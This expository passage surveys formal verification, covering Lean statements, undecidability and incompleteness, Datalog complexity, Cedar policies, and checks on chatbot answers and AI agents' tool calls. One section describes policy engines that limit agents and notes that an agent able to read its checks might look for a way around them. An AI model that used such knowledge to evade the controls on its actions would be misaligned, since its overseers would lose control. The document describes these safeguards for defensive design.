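Buzzard's first test is to read the formal statement and compare it with the claim in the paper. This usually takes a Lean expert little time if the statement uses only well-known definitions. Otherwise, the expert must also read the new definitions. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

Readers should separate what people must read from what only the machine must read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only 19 lines of statements for the whole Riemann release, but those lines also depend on the version of Mathlib they use. A later, shorter rewriting of the proof uses a newer version, in which some of the deeper definitions have changed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who checked both, says that nobody has formally proved the two versions equivalent. His *Verification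 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that a second tool also matched all five main theorems of the original release with their separately stated versions.

Trying known cases can reveal errors that a reader overlooks. The false Goldbach theorem fails when someone tries n = 20 and adds 3 and 3. Artificial Wasteland applies a similar test to the Riemann hypothesis by removing one condition at a time. Mathlib's statement is that every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, provided that s is not 1 and not a negative even number. Without the second condition, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

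David Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis lacked the condition that s is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's version must assign one. If that default value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference, and Lean can prove that the statements with and without it are equivalent.

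One can exclude vacuous theorems by proving that their premises hold in at least one case. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tests formal rules that deny requests. A rule passes the soundness check if it denies nothing that the policy grants, so a rule that never applies to any request passes automatically. Of 113 independently written rules, 12 were of this kind, although an administrator would think that they protected something. The remedy is to require that each rule apply to at least one request, which the checker can test in the same run.

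A second specification, written independently, can expose errors in the first. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and if Lean proves them equivalent, any error must be in both. *Beyond Compilation* uses a version of this idea that takes less effort, in which two language models from different families judge whether a translation is faithful. Their verdict, combined with the requirement that the statement compile, agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, the models rejected a faithful translation.

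Independent formalisations can repeat an error already in the source. One access-control policy restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system are unregistered. Three people or programs formalised the policy independently, and all three produced a rule that denies nothing.

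## What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

Even with the right specification and a sound checker, no general method can settle every question about programs. Theorems from the 1930s limit what programs can decide and what theories can prove. They do not rule out proving a real system safe, although people sometimes conclude that they do. Seeing the error in that conclusion requires exact statements of the theorems.

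### Questions that no program always answers

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program answers it correctly in every case. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a short proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops otherwise. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong.

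The theorem is about infinitely many cases at once. For a finite list of programs, a table of the correct answers would decide every case, even if nobody knew which table was correct.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to properties of the function that a program computes, such as being addition. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can always decide whether a given program has it. To prove this, we can assume that a program that never stops lacks the property, since otherwise we can use the opposite property. Let A be a program that has the property. From any program P, we can make a new one that first runs P on P's own text and, if that run ends, behaves like A. The new program has the property exactly when P's run ends. A method for deciding the property would therefore determine whether P stops on its own text, which the argument about G rules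 out.

Rice's theorem does not cover the text of a program, so a simple search can still check whether a Prolog program contains a cut. It also does not cover forbidden actions that a program takes while running. But *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses nearly the same construction to show that safety is undecidable too. The proof assumes that at least one program is unsafe, and that running a harmless computation first neither causes a violation nor prevents a later one.

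Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid (true under all interpretations). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from Robinson arithmetic, a theory with seven axioms about adding and multiplying. The theory is undecidable because it can represent every computation. Joining its axioms with "and" gives a single formula A, and a statement B follows from the axioms exactly when "if A, then B" is valid. A decision method for validity would therefore also decide Robinson arithmetic. According to the encyclopedia's *Computability and Complexity*, Turing obtained the same result from the halting problem.

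Church's theorem does not rule out provers such as Vampire. Every valid formula has a derivation, by Gödel's completeness theorem, so a thorough search eventually finds one. If the formula is not valid, the search may go on forever.

### Finding a witness and excluding one

Halting and validity are easier to confirm than to rule out. If a program halts, its finished run proves it, and if a formula is valid, a derivation proves it. Logicians call such statements Σ₁. A Σ₁ statement claims that at least one candidate passes a check, where a program can check any candidate in finitely many steps. A candidate that passes is called a witness. The negation, that every candidate fails, is a Π₁ statement.

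| Σ₁ statement | Witness | Π₁ statement |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops | a finished run | It runs forever |
| The program is unsafe | an input and a number of steps that lead to a violation | It is safe |
| The formula has a proof | a proof | It has none |
| Two Datalog programs differ | a database on which their answers differ | They always agree |
| The equation has a whole-number solution | the numbers | It has none |

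Testing can prove a program unsafe by finding one bad run, but it cannot prove the program safe, because any finite number of passed tests leaves infinitely many inputs untested.

Emil Post showed in 1944 that a question is decidable exactly when one program can list all the "yes" cases and another can list all the "no" cases. To decide a case, we run both programs alternately until one lists it. A program can list all the programs that halt by running every program a few steps at a time. Since halting is undecidable, no program can list all the programs that run forever.

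This limits every kind of safety certificate. Given a certificate format and a sound checker for it, a program could go through all possible certificates and list every program that has a valid one. If all safe programs had certificates, the list would include all of them, and safety would be decidable. So every such format leaves some safe programs without a certificate.

But many Π₁ statements do have proofs. The equation x² + y² = 3 has no solution in whole numbers, so a program that searches for one by trying all pairs never stops. A short proof covers the infinitely many pairs in two cases. If neither x nor y is larger than 1, x² + y² is at most 2, and if either is 2 or more, it is at least 4.

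### Better guesses do not decide the question

AI provers often combine a model that proposes candidates with a checker that tests them. Kang and Kim prove that the model cannot overcome undecidability, even if it is trained on every known proof.

In this setting, the proposer offers candidates one at a time, and a rule fixes in advance how many the system tries for each problem. The system answers "yes" if a candidate passes the check and "no" if they all fail. A "yes" is always right, but if the question is undecidable, "no" is wrong in infinitely many cases. If there were only finitely many errors, we could correct them with a lookup table, and the corrected system would decide the question. The proof assumes only that a program computes the proposals and the limit, so the result holds however good the proposer is.

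Without the limit, a system whose proposer eventually offers every candidate finds every witness that exists, but runs forever when there is none.

The theorem does not establish how often the errors occur. A better model finds more of the existing proofs or faults in the same time, and its errors may be rare on the problems people care about. The theorem also does not apply if someone knows how to compute how far the search has to go for each problem, because the question is then decidable.

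### Gödel's two theorems

Undecidability also limits what a theory can prove. If a theory is complete, a program can decide any statement by listing the theory's proofs until it finds one that proves or refutes the statement. So a theory that proves only true statements about programs cannot prove or refute every statement about them, because this search would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

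In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to cover every consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. Any such system has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. A system counts as formal only if a program can recognise its axioms and check its proofs.

Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers so that arithmetic could express statements about proofs. For a theory F, he constructed a sentence G such that F proves "G if and only if G has no proof in F". If F proved G, it would also prove that this proof exists, and hence that G is false. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that F does not refute G either. Rosser avoided this assumption by using a different sentence.

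The theorem does not show that there are truths no system can prove. Adding G as an axiom gives a theory that proves it, although the new theory has unprovable sentences of its own. The theorem also does not apply to some useful theories. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and so is the arithmetic of real numbers with both operations.

G has no practical interest, but some ordinary claims about termination are also unprovable in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The next term is found by replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the term after that by replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the number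 of steps needed to reach 0 has more than 100 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A short program that computes the sequence until it reaches 0 therefore stops on every input, but proving that it always stops requires a stronger theory.

By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The system F can itself carry out the argument about G, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

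This is why the consistency proof for con-leche had to assume a set theory. Suppose a theory S proves that a checker's theory T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, some finite derivation in T would end in a contradiction. S could also prove that this derivation exists, which would make S inconsistent too. Anyone who doubts the consistency of T therefore has at least as much reason to doubt that of S.

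S need not be stronger than T in every way. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent by assuming a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this principle, but even mathematicians who distrust much of set theory can accept it.

Relying on an unproved assumption of consistency is still worthwhile, as Kang and Kim point out. There is a separate question about infinitely many runs for each new program, but all the safety proofs depend on the same theory being consistent, which logicians have studied for a century.

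### Why "undecidable" does not mean "unprovable"

The argument "verification is undecidable, so nobody can prove a system safe" rests on two unstated assumptions: that the system is as hard to judge as an arbitrary program, and that no proof is possible without a decision method.

The stated premise is true of general-purpose languages. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to real computers, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states and a program could in principle check them all. With billions of bits, there are too many states to check, so the exception is of little use.

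The assumption about proofs is false. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every Prolog program, whether it finds the middle element of a list. Drabent nevertheless proves that this one does, for every list of odd length:

```
mid(E, L) :- mi(E, L, L).
mi(E, [E|_], [_]).
mi(E, [_|U], [_,_|L]) :- mi(E, U, L).
```

The program starts with two copies of the list. Each step removes one element from the first copy and two from the second. With [a,b,c,d,e], the second copy shrinks from five elements to three and then to one, and the first copy then starts with c. The specification of mi is that, for some i, the second copy has 2i − 1 elements and E is the i-th element of the first. All three lines pass Clark's test and together they cover every required fact. Since the search also stops, the program is correct and complete.

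Safety proofs for other kinds of software commonly use an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out a violation. Each condition concerns a single state or step, but together they cover runs of any length. Clark's test works the same way, with steps of inference instead of execution.

A system also need not be as hard to judge as an arbitrary program, because designers choose what to build. Drabent worked out the rules for mi together with their proof. If developers can't prove a design correct, they can look for another that does the same job. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and trying to prove it safe afterwards.

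An attempt to prove a program safe can fail even though the program is safe. For example, a program might look for a contradiction in a theory T and unlock a door if it finds one. If T is consistent, the door stays locked, but by Gödel's second theorem T cannot prove that it will. A developer who needs a safety proof in T can leave the search for a contradiction out of the program.

Undecidability is a greater obstacle for people who have to judge programs that others wrote, such as app store operators. They cannot redesign each program, so any automatic check that always gives an answer must reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones.

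### A ladder of languages

Designers can also restrict the language so that a program can always decide what follows from the rules. *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, surveys how much harder each added feature makes that decision. The ladder below combines its results with standard ones. "Complete" has yet another meaning here. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and EXPTIME those it can solve in exponential time. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains the same problems with the yes and no answers swapped.

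| Language and question | Decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without variables or negation: does a fact follow? | yes | P-complete |
| Propositional logic: is a formula valid? | yes | coNP-complete |
| Datalog: does a fact follow? | yes | P-complete in the data, EXPTIME-complete in the program |
| Description logics: is one concept a special case of another? | yes, in the standard ones | from polynomial time (EL) to more than exponential time (SROIQ) |
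| Rules with function symbols: does a fact follow? | no, but a search finds every "yes" | equivalent to halting |
| First-order logic: is a formula valid? | no, but a search finds every "yes" | equivalent to halting |
| Arithmetic with addition and multiplication: is a statement true? | no | harder than halting |
| Rules with function symbols and well-founded negation: does a fact hold? | no | harder than arithmetic |

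Description logics are languages for defining concepts, for example in medical ontologies. Unlike Datalog, they can describe unnamed individuals, but they restrict how rules may combine variables. The ladder therefore orders the languages only roughly.

Datalog has two entries for difficulty because its running time is polynomial in the size of the database but can be exponential in the size of the program. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) explains that this is because the number of instances of a rule is exponential in the number of its variables. With 1,000 constants, the sharing rule in the document program, which has three variables, has a billion instances, and a rule with ten variables would have 10³⁰. Engines avoid most instances by looking only at those that match existing facts, but they cannot always do so.

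Datalog with negation remains decidable on a finite database. Computing the well-founded model has the same two complexities as plain Datalog. Deciding whether a fact holds in all stable models is harder, coNP-complete in the data. In *On the Expressibility of Stable Logic Programming*, Marek and Remmel give a single fixed program that, under stable model semantics, can express every search problem in NP, with only the database changing from one problem to the next.

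Datalog stays decidable even when its rules are about predicates of predicates. *The Power of Negation in Higher-Order Datalog* (2025) bounds the time to compute the well-founded model of such programs. For second-order programs, the bound is exponential in a power of the number of constants, and each further order adds another exponential.

Function symbols, which build larger terms from smaller ones, end decidability. Dantsin and colleagues demonstrate this with rules for adding and multiplying, which look like this in Prolog:

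```
sum(X, 0, X).
sum(X, s(Y), s(Z)) :- sum(X, Y, Z).
prod(X, 0, 0).
prod(X, s(Y), Z) :- prod(X, Y, U), sum(U, X, Z).
```

A query to this four-line program can express any polynomial equation, including x² + y² = 3. No algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, so no engine can decide every query to the program. Deciding queries is impossible in general even for smaller programs with a single recursive rule and a list of facts.

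Some restrictions restore decidability. One allows function symbols if each rule has at most one condition, the condition is no larger than the head, and no variable occurs more often in the condition than in the head. An algorithm can then decide whether a fact follows using polynomial memory. The programs for joining lists and for list membership both meet this restriction.

Datalog with integer arithmetic is undecidable. *Foundations of Declarative Data Analysis Using Limit Datalog Programs* (Kaminski, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2017) restores decidability by letting predicates keep only a smallest or largest value, such as the lowest cost of a route. With a further requirement, called stability, the complexity is the same as for plain Datalog. *The Complexity of Datalog on Linear Orders* (Grohe and Schwandtner, 2009) shows that, on an infinite set of numbers, deciding whether a program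 derives anything is EXPTIME-complete if its rules can test which of two numbers is larger, but undecidable if they can test which number comes next.

Negation over an infinite domain is harder still. With function symbols, rules can simulate any computer, so a program can define halts(P) for programs P that stop. Now add one more rule:

```
runs_forever(P) :- program(P), not halts(P).
```

In the well-founded model, runs_forever(P) is true exactly when P never stops, so no search can find all the "yes" answers. Each further layer of negation makes the problem harder, and unrestricted well-founded negation is as hard as deciding statements that begin "for every set of natural numbers". Marek and Remmel report that early answer set systems avoided these difficulties by excluding function symbols. Programs in those systems always terminate, but programmers have to construct lists and other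 data structures by hand.

Some questions about programs are undecidable even when the language itself is decidable. Datalog engines always stop, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they give the same answers on all databases. An administrator who rewrites a recursive access policy therefore cannot rely on an automatic comparison with the old one. If one of the two versions is not recursive, the comparison is decidable, though it takes triply exponential time in the worst case. A stricter test, called uniform containment, is decidable even for recursive programs. If each program passes it against the other, they are equivalent, but some equivalent programs fail.

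### Proofs that are too long

Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to find or store. In first-order logic, no computable function of a valid formula's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide validity by checking all proofs up to that bound, which contradicts Church's theorem.

Decidable languages have such limits, but the limits can be very large. The best-known result for propositional logic concerns resolution, the rule that derives "A or B" from "p or A" and "not p or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially. With n + 1 pigeons and n holes, every resolution proof has at least cⁿ lines, for some constant c greater than 1 and all large n.

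Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later found a simpler argument. They first rewrite every line without negation, replacing "this pigeon is not in this hole" with "one of the other pigeons is in this hole". Any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle rewritten this way must contain a long line, meaning one that mentions a large share of all the variables. If the proof had few lines, we could place a few pigeons in well-chosen holes and make every long line trivially true. This would leave a proof for the remaining pigeons and holes with no long line, which is impossible.

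Most SAT solvers in effect build a resolution proof as they search, so Haken's theorem also limits their speed on these formulas. But it does not apply to other proof systems, such as the sums of inequalities that pseudo-Boolean solvers use, so switching methods can make an intractable problem easy to solve.

Some hardness results are proved outright, while others depend on unproved assumptions. Haken's bound is proved outright. So is the result that Datalog has no polynomial-time algorithm when the program is part of the input, because EXPTIME is known to contain problems outside P. The claim that propositional validity has no polynomial-time algorithm depends on P ≠ NP, which is still unproved.

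Many finer estimates used to depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for conditions with at most three parts each, takes exponential time in the number of variables, n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean ("The Exponential Time Refutation", Lance Fortnow, October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), which gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c greater than 1. Arguments that a verification problem is hard can therefore no longer rely on this hypothesis.

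The refutation does not make ordinary SAT solvers fast. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that certain random 3-SAT formulas need resolution proofs whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables. A solver limited to resolution therefore still takes exponential time on them, and any faster algorithm has to use other reasoning. Nobody has shown that every proof system needs longer than polynomial proofs for some propositional formulas, which would also prove P ≠ NP.

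## Logical policy engines and checks on AI output

Cedar, an access-policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is kept small so that programs can analyse it. Its rules have no general loops. Groups can contain other groups to any depth, but only a built-in operator can follow those chains. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that AWS uses the language at scale in its own products and services.

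### Comparing two Cedar policies

Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. These two rules, simplified from an example by Cutler and colleagues, belong to an application for to-do lists:

```
permit(principal,
       action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
       resource);

forbid(principal in Team::"interns",
       action == Action::"CreateList",
       resource);
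```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request. The first rule lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, and the second stops interns from creating any. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

Suppose a developer merges the two rules into one:

```
permit(principal,
       action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
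       resource)
unless { principal in Team::"interns" };
```

To compare the two versions, Cedar's symbolic compiler translates them into formulas, and an SMT solver looks for a request that one version permits and the other denies. If there is none, the versions agree on all requests and all data. Here the solver finds that when Aaron, an intern, asks which lists he owns, the old rules permit the request and the new rule does not. Adding the condition that the action is "CreateList" to the "unless" part makes the versions equivalent. This kind of comparison is undecidable for recursive Datalog programs, but Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar to make it decidable. On their example policies, answering an analysis question took 75 milliseconds on average.

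The repaired merged rule can still give different results from the original pair in a larger policy. If another rule permits administrators to do everything, an intern who is also an administrator can create lists under the merged rule but not under the original pair, where the ban overrides all permissions. The two versions are therefore not strongly equivalent in anthem's sense, so the developer should compare the complete policies.

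### Proofs about a model and tests of the code

Cedar's developers wrote a second version of its engine in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved theorems about that version, but they did not prove the correctness of the roughly 15,700 lines of Rust that make decisions in production (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). The theorems show that a request is denied if any forbid rule applies or if no permit rule applies, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that the engine can safely skip rules it has classified as irrelevant to a request.

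The hardest proof concerns the validator, which checks rules against a description of the application's data before anyone uses them. Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation causes an error, for example because its author misspelled "owner" as "pwner". If that rule is a ban, it silently has no effect. The proof shows that a rule accepted by the validator never causes a type error, as long as requests fit the description of the data. More than four fifths of the 5,714 lines of proof are about the validator.

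To connect the theorems with the Rust code, the developers generate millions of random policies, data sets and requests, run both versions on them and compare the results. They also test some properties of the Rust code directly. Each kind of test runs for six hours every day.

| How the faults came to light | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to prove theorems | 4 | validator never stops on certain inputs |
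| Comparison of Lean and Rust | 10 | Rust accepts octal numbers in internet addresses |
| Other random tests of the Rust code | 11 | formatter drops comments |
| Listed faults that random testing missed | 9 | Rust implements the group operator incorrectly |

The validator that never stops appears in both the first and last rows, because the proof revealed it and testing did not. When the versions disagree, the error can be in either one. In one case it was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid form of internet address.

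For access control, the most worrying fault is the one in the group operator, because many policies depend on whether a user belongs to a group and the random inputs never triggered the fault. No theorem about the Lean model could have ruled it out, because it was only in the Rust code. The developers have fixed all the faults listed.

They chose not to deploy the Lean version, although it was slightly faster in their tests, because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and faults in the C code it generates are hard to trace. They also considered proving the Rust code correct, but in 2024 they judged the available tools, including Verus and Aeneas, inadequate. Lao and Trummer's AI agents have since used Verus to prove whole database engines correct, and Breitner has used Aeneas for a Lean kernel, so there is now less reason to leave the Rust code unproven.

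Even a proof about the Rust code would assume that the application consults Cedar before every sensitive operation and gives it accurate data. It also would not show whether the policy is the one the organisation wants.

### How often policies miss the intention

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model writes a correct Cedar policy. They gave GPT-6-Luna 200 requirements in ordinary language, each with a correct description of the data, and compared its policies with ones compiled independently. The model's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 132 of the 200 cases.

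Their system, AutoCedar, raised this to 178. It works out which requests a policy must permit and which it may permit, limits much like Drabent's S_compl and S_corr. It calculates these limits from small pieces that a reviewer, either a person or another language model, has approved. The model writing the policy then revises it until Cedar's tools confirm that it stays within the limits. In an example about sharing music, a policy without the rule about embargoed tracks fails the check, and the solver returns a request in which a producer downloads such a track.

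AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases. In the 19 completed cases that did not match, the policy had passed every check, so the limits must have been wrong or too loose. In the music example, for instance, if the data record only that someone is a "band member", not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can detect the mistake.

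Vatsa and colleagues also used requirements from three existing documents, about healthcare, course registration and conference management. Directly generated policies correctly decided 109 of the 253 requests they could express, and AutoCedar's correctly decided 268 of 270. Most of the difference comes from the healthcare document, where the direct method described the data too broadly and got 51 of 189 requests right. It got 58 of 64 right on the other two documents.

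These experiments do not include policies written by people. Vatsa and colleagues cite the OWASP survey of web applications, which ranks access control as the most common source of security failures and found such failures in every application tested. The survey is good evidence that mistakes are common, but it doesn't measure what share of rules are wrong.

Having a language model explain a policy is a poor safeguard. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models can explain policies consistently and still fail to reconstruct equivalent ones, and the small differences may widen access without anyone noticing.

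### Limits on what AI agents may do

An AI agent acts by calling tools, for instance to send a message or change a record, and a policy engine can check each call before it runs. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a prototype in which agents propose changes and Cedar allows or denies them. One rule forbids an agent with a trust score below 0.8 from changing a record that a person has edited within the past hour. Cedar's theorems guarantee that, in its Lean model, this ban overrides any permission. They don't cover the trust score, which another part of the system estimates.

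Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns agents' written instructions into Cedar policies, lists this as a limitation to address. To enforce the rule that nobody may both submit and approve a payment, the application must record who submitted the payment and include that information in the data for the approval request. If that information is missing, the engine correctly applies the rule to incomplete data and permits the approval.

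*Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that can take earlier calls into account when deciding whether to permit a new one. It generates a policy from the user's request, turns it into an automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states), and advances the automaton after each permitted call. When the engine refuses a call, it shows the agent the code for the condition that failed. This helps an honest agent find another way to do its task, but the policy must then also hold against an agent that can read its checks.

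This design does not prove that the policy itself is correct. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses an answer set program to vet agents' tools, acknowledges the same limitation in its own rules. They always give the same decision on the same facts, but that decision may be wrong. The paper recommends independently written tests and formal proofs of the most important safety properties.

### Checking a chatbot against a written policy

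Companies also want to know whether a chatbot's answers agree with their rules on refunds or insurance. Since August 2025, AWS has offered a general service for this, called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the written policy into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. To check an answer, language models translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C, and an SMT solver compares these with the policy's rules M. The answer is "valid" if C holds whenever M and P both hold.

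One example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can also pay up to half the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, sold in fives, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

```
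                         without credits    with 15 credits
low-season fee               $37.50             $37.50
after discount               $22.50             $28.125
with processing fee          $32.50             $38.125
actually spent               $32.50             $32.125
with tax                     $35.75             $35.34
```

With credits, she pays $9 for $15 of the fee and can just afford the visit. The solver finds both possibilities and reports that the answer doesn't follow from the premises. When asked to judge the same answer directly, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted it.

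The solver uses logic, and when an answer is valid, the service returns the rules involved so that another prover can check the result. Both translations are statistical. To reduce errors, three language models translate each answer, and the solver tests whether their translations mean the same thing. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three agree.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions with answers, about two thirds of them valid, and ran each three times. Nobody had corrected the translated policies. The table compares the service with other methods:

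| Method | Wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions | Share of approvals that were right | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations agree | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Service, one translation | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 89.2% | 86.3% |

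From the 10 wrong approvals, An and colleagues calculate a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The soundness of an inference rule, by contrast, allows no exceptions. By their measure, a checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67% on this test. Of the 179 answers that the service approved, about one in 18 was wrong. An and colleagues prefer their measure because it estimates how often a company's chatbot will send out a wrongly approved answer. For a customer who has received an approved answer, the error rate among approved answers is more relevant, and by that measure the service is only slightly better than a single language model that approves almost four times as many valid answers.

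AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In the test by An and colleagues, the service's overall accuracy was 42.4%, because it withheld approval from most valid answers. A company whose staff review every unapproved answer may accept this, but they would have a lot to review.

All the figures come from Amazon's own researchers, and their version of the test data is not public. Most of the wrong answers in the data were made by mechanically altering correct ones, and An and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from the mistakes chatbots make. An independent test would therefore be valuable.

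Several hours of correcting the translated policy by hand reduced wrong approvals from two to none on 62 test cases about an airline's refund rules, and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. However, the people correcting the policy had used about two thirds of these cases while correcting it. AWS has since automated part of this work, but its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) notes that the results still depend on how well the customer defines the policy.

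Agreement between translations can't replace such review. *FCP* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI-generated code and other artefacts, reports a case in which independent translations agreed on a reading that differed from the literal requirement. As a result, the system issued three false certificates alongside 87 correct ones. With this failure in mind, its designers then added a comparison with other readings of ambiguous phrases, which removed the false certificates but also held back 12 correct ones.

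A valid result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may accept the claim. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block a bad answer.

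### A language model as the source of truth values

The airline's policy contained a contradiction after translation. One rule denied refunds to everyone who missed a flight that operated, and another granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. If both rules applied to a passenger, any conclusion would follow, so the AWS service reports such premises as impossible. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a logic in which reasoning can continue despite a contradiction.

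Their design also gives the language model a different job. Instead of translating text into rules, the model supplies the truth values of simple statements. For each statement, the system asks the model separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it:

| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | contradictory evidence |
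| no | no | no verdict |

Asked whether America was discovered in 1492, the model could do neither, since the answer depends on whose discovery counts.

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. For example, "Valium is addictive" implies "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese". Combined with "Valium is not addictive", this implies that the moon is made of cheese. A paraconsistent logic blocks such derivations, so the contradiction about Valium affects only conclusions that depend on it.

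Allen and colleagues prove that the inference rules of their logic remain sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The model might answer the same question differently the second time, so the system stores each first answer and reuses it. The stored answers form a table of truth values, which is an ordinary interpretation of the logic. Conversely, any such table could in principle be a record of some model's answers. The class of interpretations is therefore unchanged, and the existing soundness and completeness theorems still apply.

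The proof assumes nothing about the model except that its answers stay fixed, so it would hold even if they were chosen by coin toss. If the model wrongly confirms that Valium is not addictive, the system can therefore reason validly from that answer to further false conclusions. Storing answers can also preserve a mistake until someone clears it.

Allen and colleagues tested six language models on 400 answers to difficult science questions and 400 answers to short factual ones. They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines performance on true and false statements. For the three stronger models, asking separately whether each answer could be verified and whether it could be refuted raised the score from 0.633 to 0.699 on the science questions and from 0.657 to 0.736 on the factual ones. But the models then gave a definite verdict on only 59% of the science answers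 and 58% of the factual ones, whereas the ordinary method judged all of them. Part of the improvement may come from skipping hard cases. In about 30% of cases, the models judged the same answer both verified and refuted. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current ones may do better.

In an extended version of the paper, Allen and colleagues tested the design on medicines. They wrote 28 rules, some deliberately false, and 200 facts, from which the system derived 712 further statements. GPT-4o contradicted 92 of them, including the claim, derived for all 25 opioids in the data, that opioids are not addictive. The system continued reasoning about everything else. The test shows that a language model can reveal false rules that an ordinary consistency check would miss because they are logically consistent. But the errors were planted and concerned well-known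 facts, so the test gives little indication of how many subtle errors would go unnoticed.

### Railway interlockings

Railways have relied on computerised rules for decades. An interlocking controls signals and points so that trains cannot make conflicting movements. For example, it prevents a signal from turning green while another train has the route. According to *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), Belgian railways have used an electronic system of this kind since 1992. The same system runs at many stations, but engineers prepare each station's data by hand and might, for example, forget one of the conditions for a green signal.

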